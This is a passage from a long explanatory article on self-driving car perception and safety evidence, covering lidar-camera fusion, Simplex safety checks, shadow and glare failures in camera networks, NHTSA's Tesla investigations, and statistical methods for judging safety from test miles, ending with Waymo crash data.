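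A false alarm in the lidar map does less harm. Thrun and colleagues had the camera software learn only from patches where the map marked every cell drivable, so a phantom obstacle adds no wrong examples. But it can leave the software with no patch to learn from. If the light or the road surface changes in the meantime, the stored colors go out of date, and the software starts to reject good road and slows the car.

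When the patch contains a shadow, the labels are correct because shaded dirt is drivable. The error comes from the color model, which cannot distinguish shaded dirt from a dark rock of the same color, so even a perfect lidar would not prevent it.

An error in the pose estimate can make the labels wrong even when the map is right. For a camera two meters above the ground, half a degree of tilt error moves the far edge of the patch, 20 meters away, by nearly two meters. The road model can then include colors from ground that the lidar had not marked as drivable.

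A learner with enough data can mostly average out wrong labels that are scattered at random. But if the lidar always misses low rocks, more driving only adds more low rocks labeled as road, and the camera then fails on the same obstacles as the lidar. If the lidar misses 1 percent of obstacles and the camera misses 2 percent, independent errors would leave 0.02 percent undetected by both. If the camera has learned to miss four-fifths of the obstacles the lidar misses, that figure is 0.8 percent, 40 times as high.

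Testing the camera classifier against lidar labels would hide every mistake it had copied from them, because those mistakes would count as correct answers. A modest set of hand-labeled images would expose them.

### End-to-end learning and the independent check

All these rules combine yes-or-no answers, which leave out how strong the evidence was. Suppose one cell in 100 holds a rock, and the car should react once the chance of a rock exceeds 10 percent. A faint bump in the lidar data multiplies the odds of a rock by four, and so does an unusual patch of color in the camera image. Each clue alone raises the chance to about 4 percent, so neither detector reacts. If the clues are independent, together they raise it to about 14 percent, which is above the threshold.

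This is the best argument for end-to-end systems, in which one network learns to steer and brake from raw sensor data. The network can combine faint clues, and nobody has to guess the thresholds in between. The Tempe crash also supports the argument, because the sensors detected the pedestrian early but hand-written rules about labels and tracking wasted the information. Sandstorm is another example, since its filter threw away good laser data in the hairpin.

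The results of Cao and colleagues support the same conclusion. On a standard detection score out of 100, the lidar detector alone got 65.5. Combining its finished results with the camera's raised this only to 66.7, while the best network that merged the two data streams earlier reached 72.1. These networks detect objects but don't drive, and they differ in more than when they merge the data, but the gap is large. Cao and colleagues also gave four such networks an explicit map of how reliable each sensor is at each position around the car. The map added 1.3 points to one of the simpler networks and a statistically insignificant 0.1 to the best one, which had apparently already learned most of this information.

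A network can have the best average score and still miss an obstacle for reasons nobody foresaw. If the network alone drives the car, nothing else will catch the miss. The usual response is to let the network drive and add a simple, separate check that can apply the brakes, a design engineers call a Simplex architecture.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested one in simulation with an end-to-end driving network called TransFuser++. Their check is a geometric lidar detector. For an obstacle of height y at distance x, it guarantees detection whenever

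y ≥ k × x + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Taller obstacles therefore come within the guarantee farther away, and this distance sets the highest speed at which the car can be sure to stop.

To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. Without the check, the car inevitably hit an obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, and with the check it stopped every time. The test shows that the check works when the network misses an obstacle, but it doesn't measure how often the network misses one.

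In another test, the obstacle was in the next lane, where it posed no danger. The car finished all ten runs with the network alone but only one with the check, because the check treated the obstacle as a threat and stopped the car. When the check could also use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, the car finished seven.

Bansal and colleagues let a check rely on the network it is checking, but only for functions that neither feed the network's obstacle detection nor depend on it. The check therefore can't use anything that also feeds obstacle detection, which on Stanley would have ruled out the pose estimate. They prove that, under this condition, a fault in obstacle detection alone can't cause a collision. But the condition restricts only how data flows through the software, so failures can still coincide. Lane and obstacle detection use the same camera and lidar, so glare or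 a dirty lens could spoil both, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a stricter separation for a small rover. The learned controller uses the camera, while the safety monitor and the backup controller use only lidar. The monitor is therefore unaffected by camera glare, but it can't distinguish a harmless object from a dangerous one by appearance, which makes needless stops harder to avoid.

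The guarantee in *Synergistic Simplex* also assumes that the sensors deliver correct data on time and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. Stanley's laser stalls violated the first assumption. The pedestrian in Tempe was walking across the road, and *Synergistic Simplex* lists crossing traffic as an open problem.

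## Shadows and low sun in today's driving systems

Stanley's camera could only change the car's speed. Many of today's driving systems use cameras to steer and brake, and Tesla's rely on cameras alone to detect the road ahead, so a shadow can do more harm now than it could in 2005. In experiments, shadows clearly make camera networks less accurate. The evidence from public roads is much weaker. US investigators have linked crashes to glare, fog and dust, but shadows appear only in drivers' complaints about needless braking.

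### How a shadow misleads a camera network

The brightness a camera records depends on how much light falls on a surface and how much of it the surface reflects. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) uses a standard model in which the brightness of a shaded surface is

I = A × L × R

where L is the light in full sun, R is the share the surface reflects, and A, between 0 and 1, is the share of the light that still arrives in the shade. From one pixel, no program can tell a small A from a small R, which means it can't tell shade from dark material.

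In this example with invented numbers, the sun provides 100 units of light, and a fifth of that reaches shaded areas. Asphalt reflects 10 percent of the light that hits it, lane paint 40 percent and a dark coat 5 percent.

| What lies side by side in the image | Brighter side | Darker side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and asphalt, in sun | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| Sunlit and shaded asphalt | 10 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
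| Asphalt and dark coat, in sun | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 |
| Asphalt and dark coat, in shade | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |

The edge of the shadow has more contrast than the painted line. If the sun shines between two rails of a guardrail, it leaves a bright strip on the road with two straight, parallel edges, like those of a lane line.

In the last two rows, the shadow leaves the ratio between coat and road unchanged but shrinks the difference from 5 units to 1. If the camera's noise is also about 1 unit, the pedestrian is barely detectable. Shade also shifts colors toward blue, so a network trained mostly on sunlit roads may receive colors that were rare in its training data.

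Stanley's shadow rule classified each pixel separately. Neural networks also use shape and surroundings, and can learn, for example, that a pole's shadow continues over the curb while road paint stops there. Whether a particular network has learned this depends on its training images.

Unlike a shadow, glare adds light. If stray sunlight in the lens adds 200 units everywhere, paint goes from 40 to 240 and asphalt from 10 to 210. If the camera can't record more than 255, slightly stronger glare turns both into the same white. The image then contains hardly any data the network can use, as happened with much of Sandstorm's stereo imagery in 2004. A low sun produces both long shadows and glare, so a driver may blame one for a problem caused by the other.

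Abrupt changes of light, such as at the end of a tunnel, cause a third problem because a camera takes a moment to adjust its exposure. Flashing lights can keep the image changing. *PaniCar* (2025) followed up 16 incidents in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. It found that flashing emergency lights, mainly in the dark, lower an object detector's confidence in some frames, so the detector loses objects it had found. This effect could plausibly contribute to such crashes, but a laboratory result doesn't establish what happened in any of the 16.

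### Seven lane detectors in simulated shadow

The most detailed recent measurements come from simulation. For *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 94 road scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and rendered them with and without patterns that might mislead a lane detector. The patterns included shadows from streetlights, fences, rails and overhead wires. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 images without these patterns and tested them on another 50,292.

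They scored the results by accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of points along the lane lines that the detector placed within 20 pixels of the right position. The stricter F1 score counts a line as found only if more than 85 percent of its points are right, and it penalizes reports of lines that don't exist. The table gives the average loss over the seven detectors, in percentage points, calculated from the published results for each one.

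| Added pattern | Loss in accuracy | Loss in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections, including sun glare | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Cracks, repairs, tire marks and guardrails | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Of the four, shadows reduced accuracy the most, but reflections reduced F1 score slightly more than shadows did. Zhang and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive, but it is fairer to call it a tie. Shadows caused an average drop of 7.20 points, which their abstract wrongly gives as the maximum. The largest drop was 9.58 points, for the detector GANet.

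Across all four kinds of pattern, accuracy fell by 2.5 points at the mildest of five strength levels and by 19.1 points at the strongest. An average over that range is a poor guide to how accurate a system will be for a commuter who drives under the same row of trees at the same hour every day.

The detectors had not trained on the patterns they were tested on, so some of the losses came from unfamiliarity, and training can recover part of them. Zhang and colleagues took images that a network handled badly, found the regions where its attention was in the wrong place, and blended those regions into its training images. This raised the accuracy of two detectors by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 1.2 points for more conventional methods. A company with millions of hours of video can presumably do better, but it would have to test whether it had.

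They also tried four vision-language models, which answer questions about a driving scene in words. Shadows lowered their score by only 0.56 points. But the score was ChatGPT's grade for how well each answer matched the expected one, and a model can describe a road correctly without locating the line to within 20 pixels. The result therefore doesn't show that such models would steer better through shadows.

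The simulated images are a weakness of the study. A detector trained on real highway photographs scored 96.8 on real test images and 48.3 on the simulated ones. Further training in simulation raised the second score to 62.9. Zhang and colleagues consider the gap between simulation and reality comparatively small, which seems generous. The test scenes are deliberately hard, which explains part of the drop, but the exact losses probably won't carry over to real roads.

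### Strips of sunlight on a real road

Researchers have also used real sunlight to fool perception systems. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues showed in *Shadows can be Dangerous* that a carefully placed shadow on a traffic sign could make a classifier misread it. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports that three lane detectors of different designs mistook strips of sunlight inside a larger shadow for lane lines. Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, made the same mistake in a real car in a closed area. The car followed the false lane and drove into cardboard barriers.

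The paper attributes the false lanes to software that removes shadows before lane detection and leaves bright patches inside them untouched. *Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications* (2025) describes such software, which marks a pixel as shadow if it is darker than the image's average and below a fixed limit. This rule, like Stanley's twenty years earlier, can mistake a dark object in full sun for shadow. But shadow removal isn't needed to explain the false lanes, because a sunlit strip on shaded asphalt already has the contrast and shape of lane paint.

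The researchers used a search program to find the strips most likely to mislead the detectors. The experiment therefore shows that such failures are possible, but gives almost no evidence of how often ordinary fences and trees cause them. In simulation, one false line alone didn't take the car off course because the software relied on the curb or the real markings instead, which suggests that most stray strips are harmless.

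Simple image filters gave little protection. Tracking lane lines over time, so that the software accepts a line only if it fits the previous frames, prevented 58.5 to 68.0 percent of the false lanes. Tracking works well against errors that flicker, but a strip of sunlight stays in place on the road and so fits the previous frames. CajunBot's reliance on repeated lidar detections had the same limitation. A human supervisor may not help much, since 83.6 percent of people watching simulated drives failed to notice the strips.

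### Where testers put the sun

A test can miss these problems just by putting the sun in the wrong place. On level ground, the length of a shadow is

length = height of object / tan(height of sun)

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes tests with the sun 10 degrees below the horizon and about 23 and 57 degrees above it. These positions leave out a sun just above the horizon, which casts much longer shadows. A two-meter post casts a shadow less than five meters long when the sun is at 23 degrees, but 19 meters long at 6 degrees, enough to cross several lanes. The tests also change only one condition at a time, while the worst glare occurs when the sun is both low and straight ahead.

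*Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) treats this more carefully. ODD stands for operational design domain, the roads, weather, light and speeds in which a driving system is meant to work. Its example is a truck that reverses into a loading dock in daylight while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. The system's designers included the sun's position in the ODD and tested with the sun at 6 degrees in simulation and 9 degrees with a scale model. This is much easier for one camera at one dock than for a car that may face any direction at any hour, but a car's developer could at least record which sun positions the test miles covered.

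### Needless braking on sunny highways

The best-known field evidence about shadows comes from an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In February 2022, the agency began examining reports that Teslas braked for no reason while adaptive cruise control or a more advanced assistance mode was on. It closed the investigation on June 29, 2026.

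By then the investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, counts about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or one for every 27 cars. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers reported that this happened in sunshine, on fast roads with shadows on them.

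NHTSA presents this as something drivers reported and names no cause. The reports alone can't establish one, because people use cruise control mostly on highways and often in good weather, when there are usually shadows. If 80 percent of the complaints came from sunny roads with shadows, and such roads made up half of the miles driven with the system on, the braking was four times as frequent per mile there as elsewhere. If they made up 80 percent of the miles, the rate was the same. NHTSA says only "many", without giving the share of complaints or the share of miles. Even a fourfold rate wouldn't single out shadows, since sunny highways also have glare and shimmering hot air. Drivers whose cars brake for nothing will also look for a reason, and may blame a shadow because they see nothing else.

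There is also some evidence of a more general problem with the cameras. In mid-2021 Tesla stopped combining camera and radar data in new cars, and according to NHTSA, some of the company's complaint and field data fit the timing of that change. Radar may have been suppressing the cameras' false alarms. But Tesla changed the software at the same time, so the problem could also have come from immature software.

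NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case because drivers had faced little demonstrated hazard. This is plausible for cars that keep their distance. When a car loses 20 miles per hour over three seconds, the car behind gets about 13 meters closer by the time the braking ends if its driver does nothing. A car following two seconds behind at 70 miles per hour has over 60 meters of room, though a tailgater has far less.

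After Tesla updated the software in early 2022, new complaints had also fallen, to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA adds that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

The cars in that investigation slowed down but did not stop. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons it gave, so outsiders cannot tell whether a false alarm stopped the cars or, if so, what caused it.

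### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other investigation concerns missed obstacles and covers Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to watch the road. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles.

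NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The suspected defect is in what Tesla calls degradation detection, software that should detect when the cameras can't deliver usable images and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this runtime monitor either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also describes other crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

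Tesla began work on an updated monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labeling kept it from identifying all crashes uniformly, so NHTSA suspects there were more. The agency is also reviewing six recent incidents.

NHTSA has not named shadows as a cause in either investigation. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, defines reduced visibility as airborne matter or light sources that keep the system from classifying objects or the path ahead, and gives glare, fog and dust as examples.

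The letter is still the most useful official document on the subject, because its questions cover both kinds of error. NHTSA asks how often the monitor was right and wrong, including the alerts it missed, and where Tesla set its thresholds. For every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, it asks whether the system then missed more real hazards. It also asks why Tesla changed one degraded-visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

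NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to finish answering eight questions, including the one about false braking. The investigation was still open in early December.

### What lidar, radar and thermal cameras add

None of the usual additional sensors depends on sunlight to illuminate the road, but each has other weaknesses.

| Sensor | Cast shadows | Low sun | Fog and dust | Other weaknesses |
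|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | False edges, hidden objects | Washed-out or white image | Loses contrast | Needs light |
| Lidar | No direct effect | More noise, sometimes shorter range | False points, shorter range | Glass and very dark surfaces |
| Radar | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Coarse outlines; may confuse a bridge with a stopped car |
| Thermal camera | Cooler patches of ground | Usually minor | Helps in smoke, much less in thick fog | People fade against a road near body temperature |

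Sensors that supply their own light can fail in sunshine too. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tested infrared depth sensors on indoor robots and found that reflective floors, glass that the infrared light passed through, and sunlight strong enough to saturate the sensor all produced bad measurements. Automotive lidars are built for outdoor use and cope much better, but their detectors also have to pick out a faint reflection against sunlight.

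A thermal camera records heat, so a person in deep shade usually stands out. It can also pick up the effect of shadows, because shaded ground is cooler than the ground around it. After a parked car drives away, the ground it shaded stays cooler for a while and appears as a car-shaped patch in the image.

Radar would have been the most relevant sensor to add in the nine crashes, since it works through glare and dust and directly measures the distance to a vehicle ahead. It is unknown whether it would have prevented any of them. Radar software often filters out stationary objects so that the car doesn't brake for bridges and signs, and it might have filtered out a stopped car too.

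### The case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that sensors that contradict each other confuse the software, and that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla reportedly abandoned its own high-resolution radar because it added more noise than useful signal. Both claims come from *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated summary of public information.

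The argument has some force, because any rule for settling such conflicts trades false alarms against misses. But removing the radar means always relying on the camera, even when the sun has blinded it. If conflicts with radar had been the main cause of needless braking, complaints should also have fallen when Tesla dropped the radar in 2021. The data NHTSA describes are weak evidence of the opposite.

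On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a technique called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the problem of glare. The technique presumably gives the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, which may already have lost faint differences.

This can help up to a point. Suppose a pixel collects 300 photons from the road and 200 from a dark object. Photon counts vary randomly by about their square root, here 17, so a difference of 100 is easy to detect. Adding 8,000 photons of glare raises the variation to 91, almost as large as the difference. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts the variation to 9 and makes the object detectable again, if it is large enough to fill that many pixels. But once glare fills the pixel to its limit, the pixel can't record the difference. "Reduces" would be a safer word than "eliminates". NHTSA has asked Tesla for its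 test results.

Musk has gone further, writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sun. Tesla's engineers may be more cautious. One of the papers the company gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive, but the paper's contents aren't public.

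According to 试驾备忘录, FSD version 15, released in November 2026, adjusts the car's speed better in bad weather. Slowing down is a good response to poor visibility, but the car can do it in time only if its software detects that the cameras are failing. NHTSA is investigating this detection function.

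## What failure-free driving can and cannot prove

A long run without failures, which developers often cite as evidence that a fix worked, puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, but that limit is higher than most people would guess. Stanley drove 418 miles without a catastrophic failure, and that record is compatible with a failure rate so high that the car would probably not have finished the race.

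### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing on every mile, whatever happened on the miles before. It then drives n miles without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have made the observed run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

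(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free miles is about 3/n. Stanley's 418 failure-free miles give a bound of 3/418, or about one failure per 139 miles. A car that failed at that rate would finish a 132-mile race with probability e^(−132/139), or about 39 percent.

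The 39 percent is a worst case, not a forecast. A forecast needs an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before the test. If every rate was equally plausible, the chance of driving another m miles without a failure, after n miles without one, is n / (n + m). For Stanley in the race, that is 76 percent. When m = n, the chance is 50 percent. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again.

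Counting the 418 miles from right after the last failure does no harm if the end point was fixed in advance, as it roughly was here by the date of the qualifying event, even though it looks like cherry-picking. The distance back from a fixed date to the last failure has the same probability distribution as the distance forward to the next one.

Repeated laps are a bigger problem, because 200 of the miles came from a single run on a closed course. If a lap was 10 miles long (the length is unpublished), the car covered only about 228 different miles. For failures that a particular rock or bend causes on every pass, the bound is one failure per 76 miles, and the worst-case chance of finishing falls to 18 percent.

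### One failure in 181 trials

When a test contains one failure, the bound comes from the chance of seeing at most one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/n. In the test of Stanley's camera software, the car avoided 180 of 181 obstacles, so the observed failure rate was 0.6 percent and the upper bound is about 2.6 percent.

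That bound requires 181 independent trials, but the car drove past the same two bins on about 90 laps. If it reliably avoids some kinds of object and reliably hits others, the later laps provide no information about other objects, and the test amounts to two trials. Two successes in two trials give an upper bound of 1 − √0.05, or 78 percent.

Partial dependence falls between these extremes. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of passes per bin and r is the correlation between passes by the same bin. A correlation of 0.1 reduces 181 trials to about 18 and raises the bound to about 24 percent.

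### Failures of a kind not yet seen

After a failure, engineers repair its cause, so what matters next is how many failures will come from causes they haven't met. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is surprisingly simple:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

Here N is the number of failures so far, and N₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. Sandstorm's six episodes in the 2004 race are a small example.

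| Kind of episode | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Hit a fence post because the planner barely moved the path | 3 |
| Halted on a false emergency-stop signal | 1 |
| Hit a boulder because the corridor limits were too tight | 1 |
| Left the trail after a filter discarded good laser data | 1 |

Three kinds occurred once among six episodes, so the estimate is 3/6, or 50 percent. Six episodes are far too few for a precise figure, and the estimate depends on how finely one sorts them. If the boulder and the hairpin both count as "planned route in the wrong place", only one kind occurred once and the estimate drops to 17 percent.

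To see why the formula works, suppose one kind of failure makes up a share p of all failures. The probability that it appears exactly once among N failures is N × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by N gives the sum of p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the expected share of failures whose kind has not appeared among N − 1 observed failures.

Rare kinds of failure stay in that sum long after common ones have dropped out. The next table compares two hypothetical systems. The first has ten equally common kinds of failure. In the second, five common kinds cause half the failures and 1,000 rare kinds cause the other half.

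| Failures seen so far | Chance of a new kind, ten common kinds | Chance of a new kind, many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 48% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 30% |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | 4% |

In the second system, a team that studies 100 failures and perfectly fixes every kind it saw removes only about half of the failure rate. Driving on public roads is probably more like the second system than the first. Even in the desert, the laser stalls on race day surprised the team, although Stanley had by then driven itself more than 1,200 miles, according to Thrun and colleagues.

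### Test miles and future miles

All these bounds assume that future driving resembles the test driving. Suppose a car completes 10,000 test miles without a failure, 200 of them with the sun low ahead. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure per 3,333 miles overall, but one per 67 miles in low sun.

A commuter who drives into a low sun a fifth of the time can't rely on the overall figure. In the worst case, all the failures occur in low sun, and the same test supports a bound of one failure per 333 miles for this driver. If the test included no low sun, it supports no bound for the miles driven in low sun.

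Good–Turing estimates have the same weakness. They predict how many new kinds of failure will appear if conditions stay the same, but a new city or season can bring kinds that could not have occurred in the test.

### Why testing can't reach very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced the problem first. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Software that just meets this limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

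A possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over six repairs. On the fitted trend, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

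Trends can also be wrong. If Stanley's distance between failures had kept growing at the pace it showed up to July 2005, it would have reached about 55 miles by late September. A car with that failure rate has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of driving 418 miles without a failure. In this case the trend was much too pessimistic. A trend could also be too optimistic if a late software change introduced a rare new fault.

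*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to road vehicles. Its benchmark was the record of US human drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test must show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
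| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three, which gives 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles, or 275 million miles. The last row also requires an 80 percent chance that the test will detect the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for 275 million miles and about 500 years for 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe with respect to deaths and injuries before it goes on sale.

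The largest mileage figures depend on the assumption that the car is only 20 percent better than human drivers. A much better car would need far fewer miles to demonstrate its advantage, but nobody can know beforehand that a car is that good.

### Starting from prior knowledge

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian methods add that knowledge as a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate. With so few failures in the data, however, the choice of prior can determine the result. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the car meets its design target. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable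 result.

After a failure-free test, the worst prior has only two points. With probability θ the car just barely meets its target rate ε, and otherwise it is just slightly worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. After n clean miles,

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Let p be the human death rate from the table, and let the design target be a hundred times lower. The formula then gives these mileages.

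| Confidence in the design target before the test | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that the car is no worse than people |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

The first row nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so with these numbers the rule of three is equivalent to starting at even odds. Good prior evidence can cut the required mileage to a quarter.

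It is hard to justify 90 percent confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by established methods, and on how similar systems have performed. Engineers mostly cannot verify a large neural network in that way.

The method also requires far more driving after a failure. In the worst case, a car that met its target would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that it missed the target. If the lowest conceivable rate is 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, as in an example from the same paper, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion.

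Conservative Bayesian inference can also carry some evidence over to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter, and wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

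After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent, about the same increase as 120 more summer scenarios would give. Further winter scenarios add less and less.

The 90 percent figure is motivated by the share of difficult scenarios, which make up 14 percent of the winter driving and 9 percent of the summer driving. These totals can mislead when assessing a camera, because a season with less rain but more driving into the sun could have fewer difficult scenarios and still be worse for the camera.

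### Simulation and near misses

Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. Importance sampling simulates them far more often than they occur in real driving, then gives each failure in them a correspondingly smaller weight so that the estimated overall failure rate is not distorted.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun on one drive in 100,000. A tester runs 10,000 simulated drives and includes this situation in half of them, and the car fails in 30 of those 5,000. The failure rate in this situation is 0.6 percent, so it adds about one failure per 17 million drives (0.6% × 1/100,000). A tester who sampled drives at random would need to simulate about 17 million to find one such failure.

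The estimate depends on accurate inputs. If the situation is ten times as common as the tester assumed, it will cause ten times as many failures as estimated. The simulated glare must also affect the camera network as real glare does, and the lane detector that did far worse on simulated images than on real ones suggests that this is hard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such methods typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed inputs. A tester also can't oversample a situation that nobody has thought to simulate, such as laser data that arrives half a second late.

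Another approach is to count events more frequent than crashes, such as near misses, hard braking or disengagements (when a human driver takes over). If a car has 1,000 near misses for every crash, a few thousand miles may contain enough of them to measure. But this count only indicates the crash rate if the ratio stays constant, and a software change can easily alter it. For example, making an obstacle detector less sensitive can reduce needless hard braking while causing the car to miss more obstacles.

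A car that passes close to a pedestrian it never detected may log nothing, because the log relies on the same perception system. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test program but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

### Hundreds of millions of driverless miles

Fleets now drive distances that were out of reach in 2016. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Its fleet adds more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

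Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. For three events in n miles, the 95 percent upper bound on the crash rate is about 7.75/n, or 0.03 serious crashes per million miles. That is still only a seventh of the human rate, so luck can't explain the difference.

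The figures for single cities illustrate the rule of three. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 10 serious crashes in Los Angeles, 3.6 in Austin and 1.9 in Atlanta, but they had none in any of these cities. A clean record is convincing evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers only where human drivers would have had about three or more crashes, as in Los Angeles and Austin. In Atlanta, a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of the same record. At the time of an earlier Waymo update, the expected number for Atlanta was 1.2 and that chance was 30 percent.

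Waymo does its own analysis, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data. It adjusts the human crash rates for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, came to the same general conclusion. The institute's researchers judged for themselves which crashes a human driver would have had to report to the police, and counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. A peer-reviewed paper by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covering 56.7 million miles, had already found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

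This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the surface streets of these cities. It doesn't cover snow, or freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. It also doesn't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the latter figure assumes no deaths during the test and uses a national death rate that includes highways. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful one.

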